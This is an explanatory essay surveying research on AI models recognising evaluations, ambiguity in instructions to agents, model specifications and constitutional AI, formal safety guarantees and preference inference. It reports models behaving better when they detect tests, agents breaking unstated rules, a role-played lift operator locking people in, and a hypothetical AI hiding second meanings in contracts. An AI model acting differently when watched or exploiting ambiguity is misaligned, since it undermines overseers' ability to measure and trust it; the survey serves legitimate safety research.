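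If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests won't correct the bias this causes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of all tests. Running a million more will measure that 0.1% very precisely, but the rate in real use will still be up to ten times as high.

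In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or programming sessions, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether it seemed to come from a test. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues report that a 2025 study found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks, but that study used different records, so the figures don't show a trend.

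Such scores depend on how researchers measure them. The choice of questions changed some models' scores by up to 0.08. All the models also tended to rate real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with other companies' models, so they were reacting partly to which model wrote the replies.

Recognising a test when asked is also a capability, and a model that has it may rarely consider whether it is being tested unless asked. Evidence of how often models do so unprompted comes from their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These figures may understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without writing that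 it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in the internal activity of all six models studied.

Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues made a model behave maliciously by removing activity linked to words such as "fake". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

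Developers can also make the tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it. The replayed conversations cover more situations than most hand-written tests, reflect what people really ask, and are harder for the model to recognise as tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time for GPT-5 models. Predicting a trend is easier than predicting the rate, but it could still warn developers that a new model is worse than the last in some respect.

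A replayed conversation differs slightly from a real one because it still contains the older model's replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages in such conversations and found that models' judgments still depended on which model had written the original conversation. They suggest using conversations with models from the same family, which is easier for a developer than for an outside tester. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use public conversations instead.

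Past conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them. Even a perfectly realistic replay is only a sample, so the same statistical bounds apply to it. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for finding rare, severe failures.

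## Ambiguity in instructions given in ordinary language

Replayed conversations are realistic tests partly because people making real requests leave out details or write sentences with two possible meanings. A model that misunderstands such a request can do damage even if it has no tendency to cause harm and could easily have done what the person wanted.

### Four ways an instruction can be unclear

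An instruction can be ambiguous, underspecified, vague or dependent on context. An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings, while a vague one, like "old", has one meaning without a sharp boundary. An underspecified instruction leaves open something the speaker cares about. The meaning of a context-dependent expression, like "here" or "she", is complete only in a particular situation.

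One request can have all four problems. Suppose someone tells an AI system, "Delete the old reports and drafts in this folder."

| Problem | What is unclear | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Whether "old" applies to the drafts as well as the reports | Choosing one of two readings |
| Vagueness | How old a report has to be | A cut-off date |
| Context dependence | Which folder "this folder" is | Knowing which folder the speaker has open |
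| Underspecification | Whether to keep a backup | A further instruction |

Some requests are hard to classify as either ambiguous or underspecified. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The request was underspecified if "quarter" just means a three-month period, because both kinds fit, but it was ambiguous if people in that company use the word in two separate senses. Either way, the agent needed to ask which quarters the user meant.

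Researchers define ambiguity differently. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, counts omitted details, removed constraints and vague wording as ambiguity. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for requests that are vague or have several readings, and treats missing information as a separate problem.

A sentence can be ambiguous even if none of its words is. One of Howe and Yampolskiy's examples is "Eliminate the target with a bomb", where the bomb may be the weapon to use or something the target is carrying. Another is "No student solved exactly two problems", which can mean either that no student had a total of two or that there were exactly two problems that no student solved. If a test had four problems, Ann solved only the first two, and nobody solved the other two, the first reading would be false and the second true.

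Context often shows which meaning is right. Bartlett (1978), in *Lower Bounds of Ambiguity and Redundancy*, gave the example "The box is in the pen", which makes sense if a child is playing nearby and the pen is a playpen. He wrote that machine translation had almost come to a halt because nobody could write rules for using context this way. Language models now do it routinely, so this limit was of the "not yet achieved" kind. But a model can use only the context it has, which may not include whether the target is carrying a bomb.

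### A conversation as a Markov chain

Howe and Yampolskiy argue that people who use ordinary language can't avoid ambiguity forever. They describe a conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process that moves between two states with probabilities that depend only on its current state:

1. After each utterance, the conversation is either ambiguous or unambiguous.
2. An unambiguous conversation usually stays that way, but there is some chance that the next utterance makes it ambiguous.
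3. An ambiguous conversation may stay ambiguous, for example because neither speaker deals with the problem, or a speaker may clear it up.
4. These probabilities are all above zero and never change. If the conversation goes on forever, it will therefore become ambiguous at some point with probability 1.

Suppose that an unambiguous conversation stays unambiguous with probability 0.99, and that speakers clear up an ambiguous one with probability 0.8 at each step. The chance of getting through *n* utterances without any ambiguity is 0.99^*n*:

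| Number of utterances | Chance of no ambiguity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A conversation that is certain to become ambiguous sooner or later can still be unambiguous almost 99% of the time. If *x* is the long-run share of utterances that are ambiguous, then 0.8*x* = 0.01(1 − *x*), because in the long run the conversation must become ambiguous as often as it becomes clear again. This gives *x* = 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%.

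The mathematics is correct, but the premise almost contains the conclusion. If every utterance has the same small chance of being ambiguous, one of them eventually will be, just as a person who rolls a die forever will at some point roll ten sixes in a row. This doesn't show that any particular instruction is ambiguous, or that an ambiguity will last long enough to do harm. Howe and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a finite conversation may contain no ambiguity. They suggest that an infinite one may be a good model of a novel or a conversation that lasts for days, but both of these are finite.

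The result also depends on the probabilities staying the same. If the chance of ambiguity were 1/4 for the first utterance, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on, it would always be above zero, but there would be a 58% chance that no ambiguity ever occurred. People who work together for years may learn to understand each other better, though probably not that fast.

To avoid the conclusion, speakers would have to ensure that no utterance had any chance of being ambiguous. Howe and Yampolskiy call this computationally intractable in ordinary language, but they don't prove it or define the computational problem.

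Their more practical worry is that an advanced AI system could use ambiguity against people, for instance by writing contracts with hidden second meanings. They argue that a tool for detecting ambiguous sentences would stop working against such a system, because the system could use the tool to collect examples and learn to write more. This is possible, but the people reading the contract could run the same tool, so the system would have to learn to write ambiguities that the tool misses. That is harder than learning to write ambiguous sentences.

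### Why languages keep ambiguity

A language can use much shorter words if each word has several meanings. The English alphabet allows only 702 strings of one or two letters, so a language with a separate word for each of 7,000 meanings must make most of its words longer than that. If context always picks out the right one of ten meanings, 700 short words are enough. Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, makes the same point about everyday speech, where people save effort by relying on the situation and their shared knowledge to convey much of the meaning. They occasionally misunderstand each other as a result.

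Drawing on an argument by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Bartlett makes the stronger claim that people couldn't communicate at all in a language without ambiguity. Each word would have to refer to exactly one thing, and since no two people have the same experiences, they would have no words in common. The argument seems to confuse ambiguity with generality. "Dog" covers millions of animals with a single meaning, and two people can use it to talk about dogs that only one of them has met.

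There is some evidence that ambiguity can help when people's concepts differ. *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication* reports this result from computational models and suggests that a machine should start with a moderately ambiguous code for each new user. For example, if a customer asks for "teal" and the decorator draws the boundaries of that colour differently, the decorator may buy the wrong paint. A request for "some sort of blue-green" would probably have led them to look at samples first. The models only simulate communication, so the result is still a hypothesis about people.

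When mistakes would have serious consequences, people give up some of the convenience of ordinary language. Freestone describes how armies use standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and read-back, in which the receiver repeats an order so that the sender can correct any errors. These practices reduce ambiguity but don't remove it. Freestone recommends using language models for low-stakes tasks such as summarising and translating, but not for tasks that require a high level of trust or autonomous decisions.

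### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

Developers who build a product on a language model write a prompt that has to work for thousands of users, and they rarely think of every requirement. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten. A script or another model checked whether the answers met the requirements, and on a sample the checking models agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

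In 41.1% of cases, the models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the instructions left it out. They were much better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) than ones that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Developers are also most likely to overlook these situational requirements.

A model that meets an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. When prompts didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, one version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to give them than a version released a few months earlier. Large drops of this kind were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

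Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but when there were 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, it would meet all 19 in only about 5% of its answers, compared with 78% if it followed each one as well as it did alone. Yang and colleagues got better results with a program that searched for the requirements worth stating and left out those the model met without being told. This raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and made the prompts more than 40% shorter.

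### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, people can add whatever they forgot to say at the start. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models use such additions. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models scored on average 39% lower than when they got the full instruction at once.

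Laban and Hayashi found that models given incomplete instructions often gave a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after receiving more information. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting may answer three hours. The right answer is five, because he gains only 12 an hour.

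The main problem was inconsistency. The models' scores on their better attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

A comparison on four of the tasks suggests that the earlier conversation did much of the damage:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 |
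| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 90.9 |
| In pieces, with a last message that repeated them all | 76.6 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |

In the second and third rows, the model had the same information before it gave its final answer, but in the third it had already made several attempts. When a conversation has gone wrong, people may therefore do better to start a new one and put all the information in the first message.

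The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the conversations were artificial. Real users change their minds and sometimes never supply the missing detail, so Laban and Hayashi think the true effect is probably larger.

### Whether agents ask

A model could avoid many of these mistakes by asking a question before it starts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this with 500 reports of software problems that people had judged detailed enough. A language model shortened each report, and coding agents tried to fix the problem using the full report, the short one alone, or the short one and a simulated user who could answer questions.

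When the agents had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. These figures may be slightly too high, because the simulated user could also tell the agents which files to change, and the full reports didn't necessarily include that information.

The agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. In this experiment, each agent got either a full or a short report, so it should have asked only when the report was short.

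| Model | Needless questions, told it may ask | Missed questions, told it may ask | Needless questions, told that asking is critical | Missed questions, told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

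"Needless" is the share of full reports that the model asked about, and "missed" is the share of short reports that it didn't ask about. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about almost everything, whether or not anything was missing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model had to place pieces according to a partner's instructions. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6.2% of turns when it saw images and 8.8% when it read text, too rarely to show whether it asked at the right moments. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway, so for some models the problem is partly a low propensity to ask. It also reports that models ask even less often when the prompt includes background passages.

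The largest of the 2026 experiments, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows which gaps do the most harm. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and each of the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

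| Version of the task | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

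When the goal was unclear, the agents usually failed to finish the task, which the user would notice. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents finished the task as often as with complete instructions but broke a rule almost every time. Nobody had told them the rules, and the tasks deliberately included tools for forbidden actions. A user who looked only at the finished work might not notice the violation.

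When instructions were unclear, agents asked a question in about 10% of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6% with the fourth, even though the models were the same. How often an agent asks therefore depends heavily on the software around the model.

Nobody answered the agent's questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

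### When a question is worth asking

The best choice depends on what a mistake would cost as well as how likely it is. Suppose that a question takes *c* minutes of the user's time, that the agent's guess is wrong with probability *p*, and that a wrong guess costs *L* minutes. If the answer would settle the matter, asking saves time on average when

*p* × *L* > *c*

An agent that is unsure what an instruction means should ask if guessing would lose more time on average than the question takes. If a question takes one minute, an agent with a 30% chance of picking the wrong font, which takes two minutes to change, should guess, because the expected loss is 0.6 minutes. It should ask if it has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong files and they would take ten hours to replace, because the expected loss is then six minutes. Always choosing the most likely meaning is therefore a bad policy. Howe and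 Yampolskiy give the example of an AI negotiator for two firms that have always accepted each other's contracts. It learns to say yes, and so accepts the first contract that its own firm would have refused.

The value of an answer also depends on when it comes. Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tasks, the success rate was 40% for agents that never learned the missing goal and 80% for those that knew it from the start. It was 78% when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only 44% when they learned it halfway through. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

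In Gulati and colleagues' results on code repair, agents that learned a missing constraint 90% of the way through a task succeeded more often (68%) than agents that never learned it (56%). This contradicts their conclusion that information of any kind does more harm than good if it comes after the halfway point.

When agents could choose whether and when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through, too late to help much with an unclear goal. The instructions were incomplete in every session, though in some the gap was harmless. Gulati and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much.

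More questions don't necessarily lead to better work. In the experiment with shortened reports, when the models had to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they had similar success. The Claude model looked through the code first and asked only what it couldn't find out there. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can waste the user's time and fill the model's context with irrelevant answers.

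A model can find useful clarifying questions by writing several programs for the same request and asking about the points where they behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), an existing method of this kind asks many unnecessary questions, since two programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about, while methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. *CONTRA* describes a method that did better than both kinds with four coding agents.

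An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking the user and from not noticing the gap in the instruction. Stating an assumption takes the user almost no effort if the assumption is right. It works well for a draft the user can correct, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

These methods help little when the agent has no reason to suspect that a rule exists. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first which actions and data are allowed. But Yang and colleagues found that models follow each requirement less reliably as the list gets longer, which is a problem for users who try to list every rule.

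## Written rules, formal specifications and inferred preferences

Developers can write rules down once and train the model to follow them, instead of putting every rule into every prompt. They can also state a requirement in a formal language where each expression has exactly one meaning, or have the system infer what people want from their behaviour. But someone still has to apply written rules to particular cases, formal rules need a link between their symbols and the world, and inference from behaviour needs an assumption about how people make mistakes.

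### How developers use written rules

A model specification, or constitution, is a document that sets out how a model should behave. It may contain broad principles as well as detailed rules. One principle that Anthropic has used is to prefer the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, turns such principles into training:

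1. A model that follows all instructions answers a set of harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of a principle picked at random, and the original model revises the answer. They repeat this several times.
3. Developers train a new model on the revised answers, together with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which of the two fits a randomly chosen principle better. Developers then use these judgements for reinforcement learning.

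A model interprets the principles repeatedly during training, and its interpretations shape the new model's weights. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that whoever ranks the answers has a lot of discretion where principles conflict or leave gaps.

### Testing the rules with conflicts

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for cases where such documents give no clear answer. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that bring the two values into conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%.

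Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. If six models score 1 and six score 5, for example, the standard deviation is 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests produced wide differences across most of the models.

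Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. But five of the models came from OpenAI, which had published a single specification for all of them. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the answers complied with it. Answers they found ambiguous counted as failures.

| Requests (1,000 of each kind) | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
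|---|---|---|---|
| Random value conflicts | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When all five models fail, the specification may contain rules that contradict each other. For example, some risky information is also useful for research. Providing it may break a safety rule, but refusing may break the rule to "assume best intentions".

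Zhang, Sleight and colleagues conclude that disagreement strongly predicts flaws in the specification. Disagreement made it more than four times as likely that no model would comply, but even in the last row of the table, about 19 requests in 20 had at least one model that complied. Some of the failures may also come from the models rather than the specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present any point of view. The researchers see this as a tension between rules, but training may have made the models more cautious than the specification requires.

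The judges often disagreed too. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority verdict, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false. Another objected that leaving out well-established theories violated the specification's requirement to be accurate.

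A clear specification can also leave out something important. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. The judges passed every answer, although only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

These requests were designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't show how often a specification fails in ordinary use.

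### Borrowing from the law

Courts have long had to apply general rules to cases the drafters didn't foresee. He, Nadeem and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After hearing about a lockdown over a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

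Judges have past rulings, records of what legislators intended, and higher courts to keep their interpretations consistent. Constitutional AI has no such safeguards, so He, Nadeem and colleagues tested whether two legal remedies could help. They turned 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution into rules and had five open models judge whether replies in real conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85% of conversations.

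Much of this disagreement may arise because most conversations have nothing to do with the rule. A soup recipe, for example, is harmless but doesn't indicate a desire for humanity's benefit, so a judge could reasonably decide either way. A court would first ask whether the rule applied, but constitutional AI has no explicit step for this.

One remedy was to tell all the judges to interpret a rule the same way, for example by its exact wording or by its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though the methods that worked best varied by rule.

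The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A judge model applied each rule under twelve methods of interpretation, and a second model searched for a wording that made the twelve verdicts agree more often. The measure of disagreement was entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the twelve methods that reach a given verdict. It is 0 if all twelve verdicts agree, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly between two.

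| Original rule | Average entropy | Revised rule | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

The rule about torture became more consistent partly because it became weaker. The old wording required replies to oppose torture, while the new wording only requires them not to promote it, so everyone can agree that a soup recipe complies. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a model that stays neutral when a user praises torture breaks the old rule and arguably obeys the new one. A rule that every possible reply satisfied would be perfectly consistent, with an entropy of zero. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that consistent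 verdicts may not be what the rule's author intended.

### Why no list of cases is complete

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove all doubt about what a rule covers. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly forbids cars, but it may or may not forbid bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Even a word that has been clear in every case so far can become unclear in a new one. Someone who wrote the park rule in 1961 couldn't have decided whether it covered delivery robots.

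Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more basic problem about rules. Philosophers now discuss it mostly in the version Saul Kripke published in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. All her answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. So her past answers don't show whether she should now say that 68 plus 57 is 125 or 5. She could say she means to go on in the same way as before, but "the same way" could also mean quaddition.

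The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains the sceptical conclusion that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and thought Wittgenstein might not have approved of his wording.

The usual reply is that shared practice settles most cases. People who have learned arithmetic answer 125 without consulting a further rule, and they correct anyone who answers 5. Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves the paradox or only describes how people get by without a solution. Reiland surveys recent answers in *Rule-Following II*. The paradox applies equally to instructions between people, who manage to teach each other addition, so it is no special reason to think that AI systems can't follow rules.

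The rule-following paradox does explain why examples alone can't determine what a model learns, as with the models that became harmful in general after training on insecure code. A model trained on a large amount of human writing has probably picked up much of the shared practice that leads people to answer 125 when asked to add 68 and 57. Shared practice helps least where none exists yet, such as when an AI system can do something that no person has been able to do.

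### One rule in a formal language

Programming languages avoid ambiguity, as Freestone explains, because each symbol has only one meaning and the programmer has to state everything the computer needs to know. Suppose a developer wants an agent to obey the rule "Never delete a file the user has not named." In logical form, the rule could be:

for every file *f* and time *t*, if Deleted(*f*, *t*), then Named(*f*, *s*) for some earlier time *s*

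This settles at least one question that the English sentence leaves open, since the user must name the file before the agent deletes it, not afterwards. A simple program could check a record of the agent's actions against the formula. But somebody first has to define its terms by what happens on the computer:

| Term | A definition that a program can check | A case that it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
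| Deleted | The agent used the delete command on the file | The agent replaced the file's contents with blanks |
| Named | The file's name appeared in a message from the user | The user wrote, "Whatever you do, keep budget.xlsx" |
| User | The person whose account is logged in | A colleague typed the message on an unlocked laptop |

Under the second definition, the agent may delete the one file the user tried to protect. The developer can fix each of these cases, but others will turn up, as they do with vehicles in the park. Defining "deleted" broadly enough to cover every change to a stored file would be safer, but then the agent couldn't save an edited document unless the user had named it.

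### Systems with a safety guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that include this link to the world. Such a system needs three components:

- A **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of the world model.
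- A **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For the rule about files, the world model would describe what each command does to the disk, including whether a change spreads to copies on other computers.

The main argument for this approach is that passing tests doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They also list some specifications that should be fairly easy to write, such as one for a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens.

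A specification that rules out "harm" would be much harder to write, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the effects of a piece of advice depend on countless facts. One option is to write the specification in logic and use trained networks to recognise concepts such as harm, but the networks may misjudge unfamiliar situations. Another is to replace harm with something measurable, such as hospital admissions, but a system could then do well on that measure by making hospitals harder to reach.

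The most common objection concerns the world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that collecting enough data about the starting conditions would be very difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues have more confidence in physics, but they acknowledge that even a perfect physical theory doesn't show whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells.

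They also give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property that someone has proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The size of ε can't be derived from the proof, so people have to estimate it from evidence about the world.

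Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which is an advantage because other people can then check them. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

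People are especially hard to model. The proposal suggests describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. If the set is large, the proof may be impossible for any useful system, and if it is small, someone may behave in a way the set doesn't include. Guarantees are therefore more realistic for a DNA synthesiser than for an assistant that gives advice.

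### Learning what people want from what they do

Developers could have a system learn what people care about by watching them, instead of defining harm. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it.

People don't always do what is best for them, so the program also has to work out what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and errors, turns the reward function into behaviour, written *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that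 reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose that Tom eats cake instead of fruit every evening. Here are two explanations:

| What Tom prefers | How he chooses | What he eats |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | He always takes what he prefers | Cake |
| Fruit | He always takes the opposite of what he prefers | Cake |

A system that accepted the first explanation would buy more cake, and one that accepted the second would throw the cake away. Watching Tom for longer wouldn't help, since the theorem assumes that the system already knows what he would do in every situation. So the system can't identify his preferences from his behaviour alone.

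Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second one, absurd as it seems, if simplicity means Kolmogorov complexity. To get from the first explanation to the second, a program only has to reverse both the preferences and the planner, which adds very little to its length. Other bad explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that Tom wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that he wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake.

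A realistic explanation of a person's behavior is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects him. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper presents the claim that realistic explanations are longer as a conjecture, supported mostly by informal arguments.

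A program can infer people's preferences from their behavior if it assumes how they turn preferences into choices. Many programs assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(reward). If Tom eats cake on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the other, then e^(cake − fruit) = 9, so cake is worth about 2.2 more to him than fruit. But the same calculation would wrongly assign a higher reward to smoking than to abstaining for a smoker who has wanted to quit for years and gives in nine times out of ten.

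A program could instead assume that people usually tell the truth about what they regret, and so accept the smoker's statement that he wants to stop. It couldn't learn this assumption from observation alone, because what people say is also behaviour, and someone who always chose the opposite of what he wanted might also say the opposite of what he meant. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. The theorem shows that developers have to supply some of the assumptions, not that machines can't learn what people want.

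Dalrymple and colleagues describe a setup in which a person and an AI system have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system then has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. It still needs an assumption about how the person's words relate to their wishes. If it overestimates how often people are wrong, it may treat the command "stop" as another mistake.

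## Detecting new capabilities while a model is being trained

Instructions, rules and inferred preferences may influence how a model uses its abilities, but developers can't learn from them which abilities it has. To find out before training ends, they have to monitor the model during training. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can do this reliably for advanced AI systems.

### What Yampolskiy's definition demands

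Yampolskiy defines monitorability formally as well as in words. Take an AI system A, its possible inputs I, and a set U of advanced capabilities, which he treats as a subset of the system's outputs. Monitorability is the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which of these capabilities may result:

M(A): I → P(U)

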